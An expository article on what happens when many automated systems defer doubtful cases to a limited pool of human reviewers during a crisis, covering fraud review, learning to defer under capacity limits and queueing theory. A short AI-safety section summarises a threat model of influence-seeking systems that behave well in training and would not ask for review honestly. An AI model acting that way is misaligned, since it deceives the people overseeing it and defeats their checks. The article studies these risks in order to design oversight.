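# When Many AI Systems Ask for Human Review at Once: Overloaded Reviewers in a Crisis

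## How automated systems hand cases to people, and why a crisis multiplies the requests

When many automated systems cannot decide a case with enough confidence, they pass it to a person to decide. This is called deferral, though some engineers call it escalation. Banks use it for doubtful payments, and online platforms use it for borderline posts. A coding agent (an AI system that carries out a long task with software tools) defers when it stops to ask a programmer a question.

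Handing doubtful cases to people works as long as there are few of them and someone is free to review them. In an earthquake, epidemic or cyberattack, many systems may refer doubtful cases within the same hour, while the number of reviewers stays the same or falls. The cases pile up, and many never get the careful human judgement that deferral was supposed to provide.

### One doubtful payment

A bank customer sends a large sum to an account she has never paid before. Before the money leaves, the bank's fraud model estimates the probability of fraud as a score between 0 and 1, based on the amount, the hour, her habits, and the age of the receiving account. The bank lets payments below 0.1 through, refuses those above 0.9, and holds the rest, where the model is less confident, for a person to review. This payment scores 0.4, so it goes into a queue. When an analyst is free, he opens the case,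 reads the customer's history, perhaps telephones her, and releases or refuses the payment.

Brazil's instant-payment network, Pix, shows why banks need to check payments before the money moves. It carried about 5.9 billion transfers a month in 2025, each final within seconds. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulator of the network, reports that the central bank's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the contested value it accepted that year.

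Firms commonly let a model screen all cases and show reviewers only the flagged ones because people can review only a limited number, according to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). The threshold for flagging a case therefore depends partly on staffing, and a bank with few analysts has reason to narrow the range of cases it treats as doubtful until its usual staff can handle the usual volume. Alves (2023) remarks in *FiFAR*, a synthetic dataset for research on fraud review, that work on systems that pass cases to people often overlooks the limits of human capacity.

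Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments an hour and defers 0.2% of them to analysts, a deferral rate that produces 200 cases an hour. Twenty analysts who each examine 12 cases an hour give the bank a review capacity of 240 cases an hour. Utilisation is the incoming review work divided by review capacity, which here is 200/240, or 0.83. While utilisation is above 1, the backlog of waiting cases grows.

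### From the shock to the full queue

Now an earthquake hits the region where the bank's customers live. The trouble develops in five steps:

1. A shared shock, one event that affects many systems at the same time, makes their inputs unfamiliar. Customers suddenly pay hotels, builders and distant relatives whom they have never paid before.
2. Many systems defer more, because more of their cases fall into the doubtful band.
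3. The requests reach a common pool of reviewers, or separate pools that are all similarly small.
4. Requests arrive faster than people can examine them, and the backlog grows.
5. The remaining cases get their outcome from the overflow rule (whatever happens to a deferred case that nobody reviews in time) or from the reviewers' own shortcuts.

The overload can occur without a faulty model. The scenario assumes that each system correctly detects that conditions are unusual, which real systems often fail to do, and then defers to a person as its designers intended.

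There is some evidence that harder tasks bring more requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and the finding concerns complex tasks rather than emergencies. Still, even a doubling of the deferral rate would raise utilisation at the bank above from 0.83 to 1.67.

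A margin of spare staff is enough on ordinary days, because requests from separate systems are mostly unrelated and their fluctuations average out. Suppose 1,000 machines share one control room, each has a 1% chance of sending a request for help in any given minute, and every request takes a minute to answer. On average, ten requests arrive each minute, with a standard deviation of about three, so twenty operators can meet every request in all but one or two minutes out of a thousand. A whole year would probably not contain a minute with thirty requests. But if a shared shock raises the chance to 30%, about 300 requests arrive at once. Driverless taxis ran into a version of this problem in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Operators of chemical plants have long known a similar problem, the alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than anyone can handle them, commonly ten or more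 in ten minutes.

Even two AI systems can compete for one reviewer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, describe two coding agents that work for the same person. One has stopped to ask which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other to ask whether a shopper may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both are waiting for that person to answer. In the paper's mathematical model, the person answers at most one question per period, so every answer delays the other tasks in the queue. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no policy that considers each task separately is optimal.

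They also ran a small trial with four purchasing agents and a scripted "person" who was available a quarter of the time. When searching old records for the answer took a lot of work, agents that considered only their own task sent the person all four questions. Agents under a policy that accounted for the demand on the person's shared attention searched more and sent three on average. That policy needs a central controller that can see all the tasks, and systems that belong to different companies usually won't have one.

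Separate pools of reviewers only partly solve the problem. Two banks with their own analysts do not compete for the same person, but the earthquake fills both queues, and neither bank can lend staff to the other.

### The reviewers are in the crisis too

The earthquake also reaches the analysts. Some cannot get to work, or have no electricity at home, or have children whose school has closed.

Analysts who do log in need longer for each case. They can't reach the customer by phone, and they have to look further because many honest payments now show the usual signs of fraud, such as a new payee, an odd hour or an unusually large sum. Even then, the right answer is less clear. A pensioner who sends her savings to a stranger may be renting a room or giving to a fake relief fund. The analysts' experience may not help them decide, because it comes from the same ordinary years as the model's training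 data.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this last problem with what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more the machine handles, the less practice the operator gets, and the operator is least prepared for rare events. It is a position paper, and the studies it collects mostly concern the slow loss of skill and attention under routine use. The paper makes lower capacity in an emergency plausible but does not measure it.

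Suppose the bank's deferral rate rises from 0.2% to 1%, which produces 1,000 cases an hour. Five of the twenty analysts are absent and each case takes twice as long, so the remaining fifteen examine six cases an hour each, or 90 in all. Utilisation rises to about 11, because requests have grown fivefold and capacity has fallen by a factor of nearly three. After three hours, 2,730 cases are waiting. If everything then returned to normal immediately, the full staff could examine 40 more cases an hour than arrived, and the backlog would take 68 hours to clear.

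The timing of shifts matters as well as their number. In the Pix simulation, Zeimarani and colleagues moved analyst hours to match the daily pattern of arrivals without changing the total. Under one fixed rule for holding payments, the share of held payments that ran out of time fell from 52% to 2%. The speed and accuracy of the simulated analysts are assumptions, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction of the effect is believable. Banks can plan shifts around a predictable peak such as payday, but not around an earthquake.

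Some effects of a crisis ease the load on reviewers. Shops close, so the total number of payments may fall even as the doubtful share rises, and managers can move people from other work to reviewing. Whether utilisation passes 1 has to be determined for each emergency.

### Four things that can happen to a case nobody opens

The case can wait, which harms whoever needs the answer, such as the family whose hotel has not received its money or the programmer whose agent stands idle. Cases also tend to wait when nobody has written an overflow rule. Waiting often makes things worse, since a patient's condition can decline in the meantime and a stopped car blocks the road.

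The system can refuse the case. *SARC* (2026), a design framework for AI agents, compares the expected wait with the time in which the action can still be undone without growing cost. If the wait is longer, the framework calls for more operators, a stricter rule for deferring cases, a block on that kind of action, or refusal by default. Refusal harms honest customers, who may well make up most of the queue after an earthquake. The Pix simulation sets the harm of a wrongly blocked payment at 50 reais plus 2% of the amount, or about 58 reais on the average transfer of 414. That figure is an assumption for ordinary conditions, and a family that needs shelter that night loses much more.

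Pix itself does the opposite and allows the payment. As Zeimarani and colleagues describe the Brazilian rule, a bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which an unresolved transfer goes through. This harms fraud victims, who rarely get their money back. In the invented bank, a payment that joined the queue after one hour of crisis would wait about ten hours for an analyst. Under the Brazilian rule, nearly every such payment would go through unreviewed, and a criminal who knew about the backlog would time transfers to exploit it.

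The bank could also let the model decide, by dropping the doubtful band for the day and refusing every payment that scores above 0.5. Unlike blanket permission, this still sorts the payments, so the errors fall on both honest customers and fraud victims. But it relies on the model for the cases it had marked as doubtful, in conditions absent from its training data. It may still be the least bad option, because even a doubtful score carries some information, which a blanket answer ignores.

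No one rule suits every system. A great deal depends on which mistake somebody can still put right afterwards.

### Late answers, rubber-stamping and ignored deferrals

Overflow rules apply to cases that reviewers do not answer in time, but reviewers under pressure can also fail in ways these rules do not cover.

A late answer comes from a proper examination that finished too late to be useful. An ignored deferral reaches a reviewer's screen or telephone line but gets no response. Rubber-stamping means approving a deferred case without an examination that could have led to refusal. To keep up with 1,000 cases an hour, each of the bank's fifteen remaining analysts would have to answer one every 54 seconds, but a proper examination now takes ten minutes, so some of them will be tempted to rubber-stamp.

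*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes these failures as stages of "oversight saturation". People come to trust the automated output too much, then check repeated requests less and less carefully until they review by reflex, and may eventually disengage. Mitchell and colleagues call the second stage "approval fatigue" when it occurs among users of AI agents.

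Rubber-stamping is harder to spot than late answers or ignored deferrals, which leave old cases in the queue where a manager can see them. It clears the queue, so a manager who watches only the backlog will conclude that the team is coping. This is presumably why Reid and colleagues also want organisations to plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers catch. For the customer, a rubber stamp has the same result as a rule that allows every unreviewed payment, except that the record shows a human approval.

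### The connection with AI safety

Deferring to a person is a common proposal for what an AI system should do in unfamiliar conditions. Anthropic calls training models to recognise and act on their own uncertainty "an important safety property", one that complements permission systems and human oversight. The case for deferral is strong when a single system has an attentive supervisor, but it could become a problem when thousands of systems defer on the same day in a crisis.

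*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes such a day. Paul Christiano argues that machine learning may produce systems that seek influence, because such systems would behave well in training as a way to get it. They would make themselves useful until society could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many of them fail together. He expects this failure to come in a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong in response to a local shock, and their failures worsen the disturbance, which pushes more systems outside the conditions they were trained in. Christiano grants that any precise story of this kind is unlikely to come true as told.

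Christiano does not discuss deferral, but it seems like a natural way to interrupt his cascade, since a system that stops and asks for review is at least not acting blindly on inputs it was never trained for. Deferral would do little against systems that had already begun seeking influence, because they would have no reason to ask honestly. The five-step chain covers the easier case, where every system reports its uncertainty honestly. Even then, deferral shifts the burden to people, and Christiano expects them to falter in the same conditions because of fear and the breakdown of ordinary incentives: "many things start breaking as you move off distribution, not just ML."

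## Learning to defer when reviewers are limited

The bank in the earlier example holds every payment that scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Someone at the bank picked those two numbers, and they do not depend on how good the analysts are or how many are at work. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, tries to improve on a band set by hand by training a system to choose, case by case, between deciding and deferring. Most early work assumed that a reviewer was always free. More recent models include a limit on reviews, and the form of that limit determines what happens to doubtful cases when a crisis multiplies them.

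### The basic rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out how a classifier should trade errors against refusals, declining to answer when its confidence is low. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel argued in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) that low confidence is not enough reason to defer, because the person who receives the case may do no better. They trained the classifier and the deferral rule together, counting the person's mistakes as well as the classifier's. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed that this training method could learn the wrong rule even with unlimited data, and proposed a method that avoids this problem.

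Let m(x) be the machine's expected loss on a case with features x, e(x) the expert's expected loss on the same case, and c the cost of asking, such as the analyst's time. Let r(x) be 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it decides. The expected loss of the whole arrangement is then

L = E[ (1 − r(x)) · m(x) + r(x) · (e(x) + c) ]

where E is the average over all cases. No term connects one case with another, so the system minimises L by choosing the smaller loss for each case separately. It defers exactly when

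m(x) > e(x) + c

If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct decision as 0, m(x) and e(x) are probabilities of error. Suppose the machine would be wrong about a payment 45% of the time and an analyst 10% of the time, and asking the analyst adds a penalty of 0.05. The system defers because 0.45 is more than 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

The problem is that the penalty for asking, c, stays at 0.05 whether the analyst is idle or has 2,000 cases waiting. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the classical framework as one in which the system incurs a fixed penalty for a review and gets the answer immediately. These assumptions may be close enough to the truth on an ordinary day.

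### A limit on reviews acts as a price

Now let reviewers examine at most a share b of the cases, so that E[r(x)] ≤ b. The usual way to solve a problem with such a limit is to charge an extra price, λ, for every deferral and raise it until the deferrals fit. The rule becomes

m(x) − e(x) − c > λ

The left side is the net gain from a review. When reviewers have spare time, λ is zero and the rule reduces to the basic one. As they run out of time, λ rises until only the cases with the largest gains are sent for review.

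Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove this for any number of people and machines. Each person or machine has a constant, called a shadow price for capacity, and the best policy gives a task to the one with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting that constant. So an expert who is more accurate than the machine on every case should get the cases where that advantage is largest, which are not necessarily the hardest.

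Here are ten invented cases, with a cost of asking of 0.05 and analysts who have time for three.

| Case | Machine's chance of error | Analyst's chance of error | Net gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| E | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| G | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| H | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
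| I | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| J | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.07 |

If the machine decided every case, the expected loss would be 2.85 mistakes. With no limit on reviews, the system would defer the seven cases A to G and reduce the loss to 1.60, including the loss counted for asking. With three review slots, it defers B, C and D, and the loss is 2.06. Any penalty per deferral between 0.18 and 0.22 produces this choice.

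The machine is least sure about case A, but the analyst would do only slightly better on it. A rule based on the machine's confidence alone would defer A, B and C, for a loss of 2.30.

The system decides A, E, F and G without human review, even though it estimates that review would be better. On an ordinary day, this is a modest drawback of having a small staff.

### A backlog, or decisions the machine makes alone

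Suppose an earthquake brings four cases of each kind in the time that used to bring one, while the analysts still have three slots. A review would now be worthwhile for 28 cases.

The basic rule has a fixed threshold, so the system defers all 28 cases. Analysts examine three, and the other 25 join the backlog. Under the capped rule, the threshold rises to 0.30, and the system sends three of the four B cases to analysts and immediately decides the other 25 cases itself. Under both rules, 25 cases that warranted review do not get it in time.

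With a fixed threshold, the shortage is visible because anyone can count the waiting cases. The capped rule produces no backlog. Customers get instant answers, the analysts are as busy as the day before, and a manager who looks at the queue sees nothing wrong. But the price has risen from about 0.20 to 0.30, and the number of cases the machine decides against the system's own estimates has risen from four to 25. The rule doesn't require anyone to record either change. The invented bank's analysts could handle only 90 of the 1,000 doubtful payments that arrived each hour, so every hour the bank must either add the other 910 to the queue or let the model decide them.

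The cap uses the three review slots well. Reviewing the three best cases would prevent 0.90 mistakes on average, compared with about 0.54 for three cases taken in order of arrival. A bank with a fixed threshold can get the same benefit by sorting its queue. Deciding immediately is also better than waiting if the wait does more harm than a wrong answer. But the cap is in effect an overflow rule that has the model decide the excess cases before they reach the queue. The bank introduced deferral because it did not want the model to decide doubtful cases, and the cap removes that protection when doubtful cases are most numerous.

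Reviewers can become overloaded if the cap on their work is a share of cases rather than a number. Wu and colleagues define capacity as a fixed share of tasks over the long run, as when a hospital gives 90% to a model and 10% to a person. If the number of patients triples, 10% is three times as much work, and the person falls behind even though the system has stayed within its cap. A share does keep the load steady when cases become more unusual but not more numerous. A limit on the number of cases per hour prevents a backlog in both situations, and the model handles the remaining cases.

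Wu and colleagues' system estimates a penalty for each agent as it runs. It keeps a running count of how far the agent has exceeded its share and subtracts a multiple of that count from the agent's score. They tested it on images, tables and text, mostly with software standing in for the experts. In one test, two classifiers trained on data from different hospitals shared 2,000 medical images from a third hospital. With an equal split, the error rate averaged about 0.23, compared with 0.16 for a benchmark that learned from all the test data in advance and had no capacity limit. Neither classifier had seen data from the third hospital, so the test does involve a change of conditions, but the capacities stayed fixed and known throughout.

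### Batches, rosters and absent analysts

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* represents capacity more concretely, as a roster. Two of the three parts of its system, DeCCaF, are predictive models. The first estimates the probability that a bank account application is fraudulent. The second estimates how likely each analyst is to judge the application correctly. This second model learns from past reviews in which only one analyst saw each case, the kind of record a bank is likely to have.

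The third part divides a batch of cases, such as one day's alerts, among the analysts and the classifier. It uses a capacity matrix in which the entry H(b, j) is the number of cases that analyst j can handle in batch b. A solver looks for the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions. Each case must go to exactly one decision-maker, and each analyst must receive exactly the number of cases given in the matrix. A variant treats that number as a maximum.

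The estimates also account for how bad each kind of mistake is. In the paper's main setting, accepting one fraudulent application is as bad as refusing about 17 honest ones.

The matrix lists an absent analyst's capacity as zero. The system needs the matrix only to assign cases, not to train, so a bank could enter a new roster every morning. The batches matter too, because work that is balanced over a month may not be balanced each day, and an analyst's free time late in the month doesn't help customers whose cases arrived early in it.

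The tests used a public dataset of one million synthetic applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and the classifier shared these alerts. The experiments covered six combinations of alert rate and cost ratio, with 25 variations of each. In the central setting with the lower alert rate, the mistakes per 100 alerts cost as much as:

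- 4.79 missed frauds if the bank refused every flagged application
- 4.58 if the classifier decided them all
- 4.0 if the bank assigned them at random
- 3.63 with an earlier learning-to-defer method
- 3.4 with DeCCaF

DeCCaF was significantly better than the earlier method in five of the six combinations.

These tests were far from an overload, however. Each analyst received about a tenth of the alerts, as did the classifier, so people decided roughly nine in ten. The results show that matching cases to the right analyst helps when there are plenty of analysts. The condition closest to a crisis was the classifier deciding alone, which cost about a third more than DeCCaF, but this too was tested on ordinary data.

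The paper also warns about training the classifier and the deferral rule together. Mozannar and Sontag argue that the classifier should specialise in the cases it will keep, so their method does not penalise its mistakes on cases it passes to the expert. This is efficient while the expert is available, but if analysts are absent, the classifier has to take back the cases that its training did least to prepare it for. DeCCaF avoids the problem by training the classifier separately, on all the alerts. The paper argues the point without testing it, but the logic seems sound and applies directly to a crisis, when a jointly trained system under a cap would give its classifier more and more of the cases it handles worst.

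In FiFAR, the fraud-review dataset, Alves makes absence a setting of its own. The dataset contains the decisions of 50 simulated analysts and tests methods in 300 scenarios. Four settings determine the capacity matrix:

- the largest share of a batch that the system may defer
- whether analysts have equal or varying capacities
- which kinds of analyst may be on the team
- the absence rate, which is the share of analysts missing from each batch

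Some analysts rely heavily on the machine's score. Their reviews are worth less than their accuracy suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes as the machine.

FiFAR is useful for checking whether a method still works when few analysts are available, but its absences are milder than those in an emergency. They are random, so analysts are no more likely to be missing when cases are hard, whereas after an earthquake they would be. An analyst's average capacity in the dataset is also proportional to the size of the batch, so if twice as many cases arrive, the simulated analysts can do twice as much work on average.

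### Posts that expire while they wait

A roster shows how many cases people can take but not how long each case waits. Lykouris and Weng include waiting time in their model. They study content moderation, where reviewers are always in short supply. In the spring of 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or some four million posts a month for each reviewer.

The platform in the model makes three decisions. When a post arrives, the machine classifies it and provisionally keeps or removes it. The platform then decides whether to admit the post to the review queue. Whenever a reviewer is free, the platform schedules the next post for review. The reviewer finds out whether the post is harmful, corrects the machine if necessary, and supplies a label that the machine learns from. Each post has a lifetime, after which nobody reads it and a review is useless.

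Their simplest example has one new post per period and one reviewer, who finishes a review in any period with probability 0.5. If the platform admits no posts to the review queue, every post keeps the machine's provisional answer for its whole lifetime. If it admits every post, the queue grows by about one post every two periods, so a post that arrives in period 100 waits about 100 periods. Once the queue has run for longer than a post's lifetime, every new post expires before its review, and the reviewer works constantly but prevents almost no harm. A fixed threshold has the same effect once most cases fall on the doubtful side of it.

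The rule that Lykouris and Weng propose compares the value of a review with the length of the queue. It admits a post of type k if

β · r(k) · ℓ(k) ≥ Q(k)

where r(k) is the expected harm per period if the machine's answer stands, ℓ(k) is the lifetime of the post, and Q(k) is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The constant β sets how much queue the platform accepts in return for more reviews. With one type of post, a lifetime of 100 periods and an expected harm of 0.5, the recommended β is 0.1, so the platform admits a new post as long as no more than five are waiting. If a crisis brings ten times as many posts, the queue stays as short as before and the machine's provisional answer stands for nearly all of the extra ones.

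Lykouris and Weng prove that this rule's average loss exceeds that of a benchmark with the same reviewers by an amount that grows with the square root of the longest lifetime. For the two extreme policies, this excess can grow in proportion to the lifetime. The guarantee holds even when arrivals and staffing change over time in ways the platform cannot foresee. In simulations, the rule also clearly beat rules that ignore congestion.

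This is the best result in the field for a crisis, but it measures the rule against a benchmark that has no more reviewers than the platform does. A rule can therefore come close to the best possible outcome and still do terribly. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which posts arrive while no reviewer is at work, and reviewers turn up only after the last post has expired. No policy can get a single post reviewed in time, even though total capacity equals the total number of posts and a planner who compared the two would expect no loss.

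They also warn that reviewers label only the posts they see, and see them late. Suppose text posts are harmful half the time and videos 95% of the time, but the machine has no labelled videos yet. Texts have a much longer lifetime, so the text queue is always longer, and the scheduler always picks from the longer queue. It is then nearly certain that no reviewer ever sees a video, and the machine continues to keep them all. The remedy is a separate priority queue with room for one post, reserved for types that still have too few labels. In an emergency, new types of post are likely to appear when the queue for familiar ones is already long, so this reserved place could help a lot.

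The provisional answer suits posts, because a platform can restore a post that it removed by mistake, but it would not suit instant payments.

### A threshold that falls as the backlog grows

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate directly how the threshold should respond to a queue. In their model, a language model answers a question and reports a confidence level. The system either gives the user that answer or sends the question to a pool of experts. Let h be the probability that an answer at this confidence level is right, b the number of questions already waiting, and C the cost of a wrong answer. The best policy defers when

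h < 1 − M(b)/C

M(b), the marginal cost of one more deferral, is the review fee plus the expected extra cost of waiting, now and later, from making the queue one question longer. It also depends on the time left in the run. The right-hand side is the threshold, which falls as the backlog grows.

In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts finish a review in any round with probability 0.35, and the queue has room for eight questions. In the final round, the formula can be worked out by hand. A question that joins behind b others waits on average (b + 1)/0.35 − 1 further rounds, with a penalty of 0.03 for each. With an empty queue, the system defers answers that have less than a 69% chance of being right. With four questions waiting, the threshold falls to 35%. With seven, it falls to 9%, so an answer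 with a 10% chance of being right goes straight to the user.

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed penalties. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 10 instead of 1, the threshold with seven questions waiting would be 91%, and nearly every doubtful answer would still go to the experts. But once eight questions are waiting, the system cannot defer another, and the language model answers alone even if a mistake would be disastrous. Anyone using this design for a dangerous task therefore has to think about what happens when the queue is full at least as carefully as about the formula.

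The system starts without h and can estimate it only from the questions it defers, after the experts have answered them. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it assume the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far. If it used the plain average, an early overestimate could make it stop deferring questions, and it would then get no more reviews to correct the error.

They tested the method on two sets of math problems and one set of medical exam questions, using small Qwen language models. The model answered each question 20 times, and they used the share of answers that agreed as its confidence. One question arrived per round for 100,000 rounds, nearly three times as fast as the experts could review them.

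On the mathematics problems, confidence was a fairly good guide to accuracy, and a simple rule that used it without adjustment did about as well as the basic learning method. On the medical questions, accuracy barely changed with confidence until all the answers agreed, and even then the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. The simple rule's shortfall from the best possible policy on these questions was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning method. So a rule that rations reviews by confidence can fail badly if nobody has checked the confidence against real outcomes.

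### Agents that ask a mentor

Separate theoretical work considers agents for which a single mistake may be irreparable. An ordinary learning agent tries things and learns from failure, which is no use if the first failure is a catastrophe. The proposed solution is to give the agent a mentor it can ask.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an idealised agent that keeps a set of possible models of the world and judges each plan by the model in which that plan turns out worst. At any step, the agent may defer to a mentor. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls towards zero.

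In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell instead multiply together an agent's chances of getting through each round safely. A 99% chance in each of 100 rounds leaves a 37% chance of surviving them all. They show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if an ordinary online learner could learn the mentor's behaviour, and lessons carry over between similar situations, the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero.

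Both theories assume that the mentor answers every question in time. This assumption can fail even as questions become rarer, because the falling rate is a long-run average for one agent. Like the machines in the shared control room, many agents that rarely ask can all ask at once after a shared shock, even if each asks as seldom as the theory predicts.

The theories also don't specify what an agent should do when its question goes unanswered. Its designers would have to add an overflow rule, and the guarantees would not cover it. The proofs are a good argument for having a mentor, and they show how much of the agent's safety depends on the mentor being available.

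### What a crisis does to the assumptions

The capacity models differ in how well they handle unstable arrivals. Wu and colleagues and Saketos and colleagues treat cases as independent draws from a fixed distribution. Lykouris and Weng let the number and mix of posts vary, but they assume that the chance of a given type of post being harmful stays the same. An earthquake changes that chance too, for example for posts in which a stranger appeals for money.

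A learning system may be slow to detect a drop in accuracy. Suppose reviews have shown that answers at a certain confidence level are right 90% of the time. With the costs that Saketos and colleagues use, the threshold for deferring never exceeds 69%, so the system stops deferring these answers and receives no further labels for them. If their real accuracy then falls to 50%, nothing in the method will reveal it.

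Capacity is just as uncertain, and DeCCaF needs someone to enter it in the matrix. If the bank's roster lists 240 reviews an hour but the depleted staff can manage only 90, the solver will send 240, and 150 cases an hour will join a queue that the model doesn't account for. Rules that respond to the actual backlog are safer here, because the system defers less when slow reviewers make the queue longer.

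But under such rules, if tired reviewers start rubber-stamping, the queue gets shorter and the system sends them more cases, as though capacity had increased. It also learns from their approvals as if they were correct. Neither backlog model can represent this, because both assume that reviewers always find the right answer. Models of reviewer fatigue exist, but they come from queueing theory, not learning to defer.

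DeCCaF allows for analysts' mistakes, but it estimates their error rates from past reviews, which were done on ordinary days. If the analyst's chance of error on case B rises from 10% to 35% because the customer cannot be reached by phone, the net gain from reviewing B drops from 0.30 to 0.05. Cases C, D, E, F and G would then be better uses of the slot, but a system with the old estimates would still send B.

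Rationing also requires a meaningful ranking of cases. In the ten-case example, the best three reviews prevent 0.79 mistakes, while three picked at random prevent 0.34 on average, so more than half the benefit of scarce reviewers comes from choosing the right cases. The ranking can fail even on ordinary data. At the most extreme cost ratio tested in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, the estimates of whether an analyst would be right ranked decisions worse than chance. DeCCaF did no better than random assignment at that cost ratio when the alert rate was the lower one.

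A system that can recognise an earthquake may correctly mark all 1,000 payments in an hour as unfamiliar and still have no reliable way to choose the 90 that analysts should see.

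## What overload does to a queue and to the people serving it

Ranking cases perfectly still leaves too few reviewers to examine them. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can show how bad the shortage gets, how long it lasts and who waits. Its standard formulas assume that reviewers work at the same speed and with the same care however long the line is, but a smaller group of models drops that assumption.

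Suppose 500 automated systems share one team of reviewers. Each system makes 120 decisions an hour and defers 1% of them, so the team receives 600 cases an hour. At three minutes per review, one reviewer can examine 20 cases an hour and the team of 36 can examine 720. Utilisation is 600/720, or 0.83.

### An ordinary hour

In the standard model of a queue with several servers, cases arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate. Review times vary randomly around their average, and whoever is free takes the oldest waiting case. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) uses this model for a pool of experts who handle whatever an AI system escalates, and adds a penalty for delay that rises with the backlog.

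Let λ be the number of cases that arrive per hour, μ the number one reviewer can examine per hour, and s the number of reviewers. The load, a = λ/μ, is the average number of reviewers the work keeps busy. For this team it is 600/20 = 30. Utilisation, ρ, is a/s.

The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published the formula for the probability that a new case has to wait in 1917. It is now known as Erlang C:

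C = (aˢ/s!) / [ (1 − ρ) · (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aˢ⁻¹/(s−1)!) + aˢ/s! ]

Each term aᵏ/k! is the relative weight of the situation in which exactly k reviewers are busy. The formula compares the situations that leave nobody free with all possible situations. The average wait is then

W = C / (sμ − λ)

where the denominator is the team's spare capacity. For the 36 reviewers, C is 0.21 and W is about six seconds. Nearly four cases in five go straight to a reviewer, although the reviewers are busy 83% of the time.

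| Deferral rate | Cases per hour | Utilisation | Share that must wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 600 | 0.83 | 21% | 6 seconds |
| 1.10% | 660 | 0.92 | 51% | 30 seconds |
| 1.17% | 700 | 0.97 | 81% | 2.4 minutes |
| 1.20% | 720 | 1.00 | nearly all | grows without limit |

Two extra deferrals per thousand decisions use up the team's spare capacity. *SARC*, which applies the same formula to AI agents, concludes that an architect must choose the rule for deferring cases and the number of people who will answer them together.

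The short waits on an ordinary day depend on sharing. If each of the 36 reviewers had a separate line with a thirty-sixth of the cases, the average wait would be 15 minutes, because one reviewer could sit idle while a colleague had five cases waiting. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain how this advantage grows with size. Random arrivals make the load fluctuate by roughly its square root, so a manager can staff by the rule

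s = a + β√a

where a larger β means that fewer cases wait. The example has six reviewers more than its load of 30, which corresponds to a β of about 1.1. A team with 100 times the load would need only ten times as many spare reviewers to give about the same service. This is square-root staffing, and it is the reason large call centres can keep their staff very busy without making most callers wait.

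### Four hours at 8%

A shared shock now raises the deferral rate to 8% for four hours. The team receives 4,800 cases an hour and utilisation is 6.7. Erlang's formula does not apply when utilisation is above 1, because the wait never settles around an average, but subtraction gives the backlog. Every hour, 4,080 more cases arrive than the reviewers can examine, so after four hours 16,320 are waiting.

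Pooling no longer helps, because it works by putting idle reviewers to use and nobody is idle. Thirty-six separate lines would have the same total backlog.

The wait equals the backlog divided by the number of cases the team completes per hour. This follows from Little's law, a general result about queues. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review of AI output, uses the law to make a related point. A cap on each reviewer's workload protects the quality of the reviews, but it does not limit the backlog if cases keep arriving faster than reviewers can clear them. In the example, a case deferred at the end of the fourth hour has 16,320 others ahead of it and waits almost 23 hours.

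Then the deferral rate returns to 1%. The team can now review 120 more cases an hour than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes 136 hours, nearly six days of round-the-clock work. If the reviewers keep taking the oldest case first, the 81,600 cases that arrive during that time also have to wait. Of the total hours that cases spend in the queue, 97% come after the shock has ended.

The recovery time is the backlog divided by the spare capacity, so small changes in staffing can change it greatly. Six more reviewers would double the spare capacity and halve the recovery time to 68 hours. If six of the original 36 stayed away after the shock, there would be no spare capacity and the backlog would never clear. With seven absent, ordinary cases alone would make the backlog grow. A rise in the average review time from 3 minutes to 3.6 would have the same effect as six absences.

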